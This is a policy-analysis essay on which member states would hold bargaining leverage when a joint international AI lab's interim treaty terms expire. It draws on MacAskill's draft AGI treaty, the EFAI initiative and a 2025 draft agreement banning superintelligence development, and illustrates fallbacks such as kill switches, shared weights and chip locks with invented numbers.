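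Rules about assets can have a larger effect, because they weaken one member's fallback and may strengthen the other's. By Grossman and Hart's reasoning, a member may invest less if it knows that another will keep the equipment. Intelsat's members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what they had paid, so no member could claim a particular satellite. A member that left still had to pay what it owed and a share of the future costs of contracts already signed. If it and the committee could not agree on the amount within three months, the committee decided. This protected the members that stayed, but a government that expected to leave would have had reason to contribute less from the start.

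These devices are easiest to agree on before the founders know which of them will later prefer a lapse. A founder that already expects to grow stronger can see that a continuation default or a long term will reduce its leverage. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* implies that it will ask for a larger share at the start in return for accepting either.

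## Which members of a joint AI lab would hold the leverage

The states that owned a joint AI lab would contribute money, staff, chips or electricity, and would share control over the advanced AI systems they built. The most detailed draft treaty for such a lab copies Intelsat's plan of starting with interim terms and replacing them later. But it has no clause like the one that kept Intelsat's interim terms in force when the members missed the target date for replacing them.

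### What exists in 2026

No joint lab that includes the United States exists, and no government is publicly known to be negotiating one. The nearest project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the non-profit laboratory will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years. The seven governments also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems.

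The governments still have to set up the public consortium that will be the laboratory's shareholder. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the governments expect operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a joint lab for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The lab's computing power looks modest for that purpose. A hundred million chip-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. If each performed 400 trillion operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, together they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year. The draft treaty discussed below regulates training runs above 10²⁷ operations, about seven times as many. EFAI's founders emphasise long-term research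 instead, such as models of how the physical world behaves.

EFAI will face renewal in the early 2030s, when the five-year pledges run out. As with the space station, the partners' contributions would end but the organisation would still exist. The private partners could then ask for concessions in return for further support, perhaps better commercial rights to the results. The founders have not yet published the licences for using those results.

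Canada and Germany have together promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). LawZero is a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. The two governments pay for much of its work, but states do not govern it under a treaty.

Other governments have concentrated on regulation rather than a shared laboratory. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Britain did not sign, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to lead work on a global AI agreement, according to *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026).

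### MacAskill's draft treaty

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty by the philosopher William MacAskill. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents most of this research as work in progress that its authors do not plan to continue. No government has adopted the draft, but it is useful as a test case.

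The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and the other half in other founding countries. China could join later, but not as a founder.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent |
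| The eight other founders together | 15 per cent |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10 per cent |
| Buyers, including other states and companies | 23 per cent |

Votes are allocated according to equity, but companies get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, need a two-thirds majority.

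How much influence this gives the other founders depends on how the project counts votes. If it counts them out of all equity, the nine founders together have 67 per cent, barely enough for a major decision, so even a small founder could block one unless later members voted for it. But if only the founders have voting shares and the project counts only those, the United States has 52 votes out of 67, or 78 per cent, and could take every major decision by itself.

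Under MacAskill's proposal, at least two-thirds of the founders would also have to approve any major decision, the trained models would be divided among the founders, and the data centres would have kill switches. These three limits on American power appear in his description of the project but not in the draft treaty text. Governments that signed the text as it stands would give the United States its large share without them.

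The members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If they built AGI in 2032, for example, their deadline would be 2037. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when they had reached AGI. A member that expected to gain from the deadline would have reason to press the committee for an early date.

The published text has no rules for a missed deadline, withdrawal, or winding up the project. MacAskill does not specify how the members would adopt the definitive arrangements. If these arrangements count as amendments, the United States can block them, while a smaller founder may or may not be able to.

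### If the members miss the deadline

A failure to agree could lead to three outcomes, each of which would favour different members.

| Outcome | Who gains most | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty lapses | The United States | Members without their own developers |
| The interim terms continue | The United States, and members that want to keep the limits on training | Members that expected more votes |
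| The members divide the assets | Members that could not have built the models themselves | Members that fear the spread of powerful systems |

If the treaty lapsed, the United States would still have half the computers on its territory. The company that built the models would probably be American, since MacAskill gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Under the draft, the project owns the models, but the other founders might find it hard to enforce that ownership against the country where the machines and engineers are.

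Continuation would also suit the United States, because it would keep its 52 per cent. Intelsat's European members used the negotiations on permanent terms to cap the American vote at 40 per cent. The smaller founders might hope for something similar, but under continuation the United States could refuse. However, the limits on training outside the project would stay in force, which would protect members that want development to go slowly.

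If the members divided the lab's assets, each one's share would depend heavily on the rule they used. The United States would get 52 per cent of the computers if the members divided them by equity, half if each kept those on its own territory, and a ninth if the founders took equal shares. The members would not have to divide a model, because each can have a complete copy. A copy would be worth most to a member that could not have trained the model, provided it had enough chips to run it. But up to nine governments would then separately control the same powerful system.

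The most natural reading of the draft is that its terms continue past the deadline. A deadline for making new arrangements is not by itself an end date, and under the Vienna Convention a treaty without an end date normally continues until its parties agree to end it. A dissatisfied member could reply that the word "interim" shows the founders never meant the terms to last. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could have had a similar dispute in 1995. Members of a joint AI lab might have only weeks or months to settle such a dispute before one of them gained a decisive lead.

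### What each member would fall back on

The United States would host much of the computing power and has the leading developers. Events in 2026 showed how little its partners can do if it decides to exclude them. Anthropic had given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to its most advanced model, Mythos. Less than two weeks later, the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited version (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The government also stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, but later lifted both restrictions. Also in 2026, Anthropic withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute for the first time, according to The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026).

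The host still needs equipment from abroad. Forethought argues that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for communications satellites. The clearest example is the Netherlands, which has no frontier AI developer but is home to ASML. According to Open Canada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World*, ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and almost no other company can. If the lab closed, the Netherlands could offer machines in exchange for access to American or Chinese models, so its lapse value depends on what the United States or China would give for the machines.

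Members that mainly contribute money or staff have less to bargain with. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, though several together could keep some technological independence. MacAskill estimates that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. EFAI's initial funding of more than €1 billion is roughly a thousandth of that.

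These members can still improve their fallback before a deadline. The Canadian AI company Cohere has agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha. ASML and the French developer Mistral plan to build European computing capacity, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. Such projects would help their countries in a later negotiation, even if they never matched the best American systems, because those countries would lose less if the joint lab closed.

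China's position would be different because it has its own developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would need a couple of years. These are rough 2025 estimates, but they suggest that China could compete seriously after a lapse, while most other members could not.

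If China joined MacAskill's project, it could buy frontier chips but would have to give up large training runs of its own. If the agreement lapsed, China would lose the right to buy the chips and be free to do large training runs again. Its position would then depend largely on how many advanced chips it could make or had already bought, so stockpiling chips while a member would raise its lapse value.

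Some governments might also join mainly to slow development, perhaps including some of the 21 that called for mandatory testing. Because a lapse could lead to the uncontrolled race they had joined to prevent, these governments might accept poor terms to keep the lab going, and their partners would probably know this.

All these positions depend on how far the leading systems are ahead of free or inexpensive ones, a gap that Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, a member that loses access to the lab can use a cheap system that is nearly as good. If progress is fast and the gap is large, that member could fall far behind, and the host would gain much more from acting alone. Winter-Levy expects the United States to restrict access most in this second case. Founders cannot know which case will apply when the term ends.

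### Two fallbacks: an illustrative calculation

MacAskill's draft forbids members to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approves. If this rule ended with the treaty, the members could race one another. If it survived, nobody would be left to give approval, so the rule would amount to a ban on frontier training. One sentence in the treaty could determine which of these outcomes followed.

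The table compares the two for five types of member, using invented numbers. Renewing the lab is worth 100 to the five together, and all of them must consent. Nash's rule, extended to five members, gives each one what it would have if the agreement lapsed, plus a fifth of what renewal adds to the group's total.

| Member | Lapse value if a race follows | Share after renewal | Lapse value if a ban follows | Share after renewal |
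|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host with leading developers | 35 | 40 | 10 | 15 |
| Supplier of chips or machines | 15 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Contributor of money or staff | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Rival with its own developers | 20 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Member that wants slow development | 0 | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 75 | 100 | 75 | 100 |

If the alternative to the lab is a ban instead of a race, the member that wants slow development moves from last place to first, because a race is its worst outcome and a ban gives it much of what it wanted from the lab. The host falls from 40 to 15, because a ban would stop it from using its lead. The supplier also does worse, since fewer customers would need its products. The rival's position changes least, because it would lose its chance of winning a race but no longer risk being left behind.

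If the present terms gave each of the five members 20, the host would prefer a lapse to renewal on those terms if a race would follow. The member that wants slow development would prefer a lapse if a ban would follow, and might even want the lab to close no matter what the others offered. If that member valued the ban at 60 instead of 30, the five lapse values would add up to 105, more than the 100 to be shared, and no renewal could satisfy everyone.

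These results assume that the ban would hold. If the members thought it equally likely to hold or collapse into a race, the host's lapse value would be 22.5 and the value for the member that wants slow development would be 15, so the host would still have the stronger position. With these numbers, the member that wants slow development has the stronger position only if the chance that the ban holds is above about 64 per cent. That member therefore needs a ban that its partners expect governments to enforce.

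Under the race fallback, the host may also get less than the calculation suggests. In the three-player experiment described earlier, when every player had to agree, those with a very large fallback earned less than theory predicted. The smaller founders might similarly refuse terms that seemed unfair, even if refusing left them somewhat worse off.

### Withholding chips and machines

MacAskill lists several threats that other countries could make to persuade the United States to join. Suppliers could refuse to sell it chips or chip-making machines, or sell them to China instead. Countries could also forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or close their markets to American AI. They could make the same threats again when the interim terms expired.

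How much a supplier's refusal would hurt the host depends on how long the race lasts. The chips the host already owned would keep working. But if new supplies would have doubled its computing power each year, going without them would leave it with about 71 per cent of what it would otherwise have had after six months, and 25 per cent after two years. If one developer could win within six months, the refusal might come too late to matter.

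If the Dutch company ASML stopped selling chipmaking machines, factories that already had them could continue to produce chips, although they would eventually need parts and repairs. A halt in deliveries from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, would affect supply sooner. But MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, so Taiwan might have no part in the founders' negotiations.

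The supplier's leverage also depends on how much it would lose by withholding supplies. Suppose that, in the table's race fallback, withholding them after a lapse would lower the host's payoff by 10 and the supplier's by 2. The supplier's share of a renewal would rise from 20 to 20.4, the host's would fall from 40 to 32.4, and each of the other three members would gain 2.4. Those three would get most of the benefit of the threat, although the supplier would take the loss from carrying it out.

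If the host had stockpiled chips, it would lose only 4 when the supplier withheld its machines. The supplier's share would then fall to 19.2, and the supplier would do better not to make the threat. The other members could change this by promising to compensate the supplier, perhaps by buying the machines themselves. This gives smaller democracies a practical reason to form a coalition before they approach the United States, as MacAskill suggests.

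A supplier can also protect itself by delivering in stages. If it hands over ten years' worth of equipment at the start, it has little left to withhold at renewal and is exposed to hold-up. The host, by contrast, would want large deliveries early. Founders who expect the lab to need the supplier for years could tie each delivery to continued access to the models.

### Shared weights and kill switches

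A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. In MacAskill's proposal, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, if technically feasible. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. The founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches in all the data centres. MacAskill intends both measures to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI.

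Joint control of the model might fail when the treaty lapsed. The project has to unlock the weights in some form to run the model, so a host that controls the building might be able to copy them. The American engineers who trained the model could also train another. If the United States had a six-month lead over China, as estimated in 2025, it could spend four months retraining and stay ahead, but it would lose its lead if the work took eight.

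A kill switch has a similar weakness. Once the United States no longer accepted the treaty, it could try to disconnect the switches on its territory, so the other founders might have to use them before the treaty expired. That would shut down an ally's data centres while China's kept running. A founder that feared Chinese leadership more than American leadership would probably not use them, and the United States could guess that.

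Even a reliable switch could shift leverage from the host to a rival. If it cut the host's lapse value in the race example from 35 to 15 and left the others unchanged, the host's share would fall from 40 to 24, and the rival with its own developers would get the largest share, 29. To avoid this, founders would also need a way to shut down the rival's chips.

Scher and colleagues describe an alternative in which chips have built-in locks and keep working only while several governments approve. After a lapse, the locks would be more useful than a kill switch because the other governments could disable the chips by doing nothing, whereas a kill switch would require them to act, possibly during a crisis. The locks would make a race less attractive to any member whose chips had them, including the host, as long as that member could not remove the locks or obtain chips without them.

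### A member that fears the race

A host might not want a race even if it would probably win. In the table, its lapse value of 35 might represent a 75 per cent chance of winning, worth 45, and a 25 per cent chance of losing, worth 5. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the race ends in a disaster worth −100, the lapse value falls to 21.5. With a 25 per cent chance of disaster, it falls to about 1. The host would prefer the ban, which is worth 10 to it, if it put the chance of disaster above about 19 per cent.

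Estimates of the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong vary widely, even among people who build the systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance at 10 to 25 per cent, according to Scher and colleagues. With the invented values used here, a host would choose the race if it believed the lower figure and the ban if it believed the higher one.

Fear of disaster weakens a member's bargaining position mainly when its partners do not share it. If only the host expects a 10 per cent chance of disaster, its share of a renewal falls from 40 to about 29. If all five members expect the same risk, the host still gets 38, because the danger lowers everyone's lapse value by a similar amount. Shared fear makes the members more eager to renew but has little effect on how they divide the gains.

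A government that wants leverage has a reason to sound less worried than it is. The National reported that in September 2026 Donald Trump dismissed calls for controls on the race to superintelligence, although the heads of leading AI companies had supported them. His government could threaten to race more convincingly than the 21 governments that had publicly called for controls. But AI could advance a lot before a deadline in the 2030s or 2045, and another American president might see the danger differently.

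The host's threat is also weaker if the host needs its partners to keep the race safe. For example, it may rely on them to stop the theft of its models or to prevent companies from moving their research abroad. If they would stop helping after a lapse, the host should expect a more dangerous race than it could have run with their support.

### The 2025 draft with no end date

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement that would instead stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until governments could allow it safely. They expect this might take decades. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft, and restrict research that could make training more efficient. Inspectors would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16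 H100s.

Article XV gives this agreement unlimited duration, so no member could use an approaching end date to demand concessions. The members would hold a review conference every three years, but the agreement would continue whatever the conference decided. Amendments would need consensus in an Executive Council that initially consisted of the United States and China, so either country could block a change and keep the old terms. Other members could recommend amendments but not adopt them.

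A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. New START used nearly the same condition but required only three months' notice. The larger difference is that, during the notice period, the departing state would have to hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it appeared to be developing superintelligence after leaving, it would still face what the draft calls Protective Actions, which could include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, other governments would first try measures such as sanctions.

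These rules would make withdrawal a poor threat for most states. A country with few chips would lose little by leaving, but it still would not be free to build superintelligence. A country that makes advanced chips would lose an important industry. The rules would constrain the United States and China less, because enforcing them against either could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to enforce, noting that sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

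If the whole agreement collapsed, the states with the most chips and experienced researchers would probably gain first. The draft allows existing chips to keep running approved AI systems, so their owners would not have to rebuild their data centres. The United States might start with an advantage, but years without frontier training could have eroded its six-month lead.

A state that had cheated might gain even more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI has fallen threefold each year. If a government secretly kept up that pace for four years, it would need about an eightieth as much computing as a state that had obeyed the research ban. A small secret team might not progress that fast, but even part of this advantage would matter if everyone could suddenly resume training. Honest members who suspected another member of having such an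 advantage might also be reluctant to end the agreement.

Governments could combine the two drafts by allowing a joint lab to operate under a continuing ban. Scher and colleagues mention an internationally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions. If governments lifted the restrictions for everyone when the lab opened, its closure could lead to a race. An exception for the lab alone would leave the ban in force when the lab's term ended. The host would then have much less to gain from letting the lab close, but also more reason to refuse to join.
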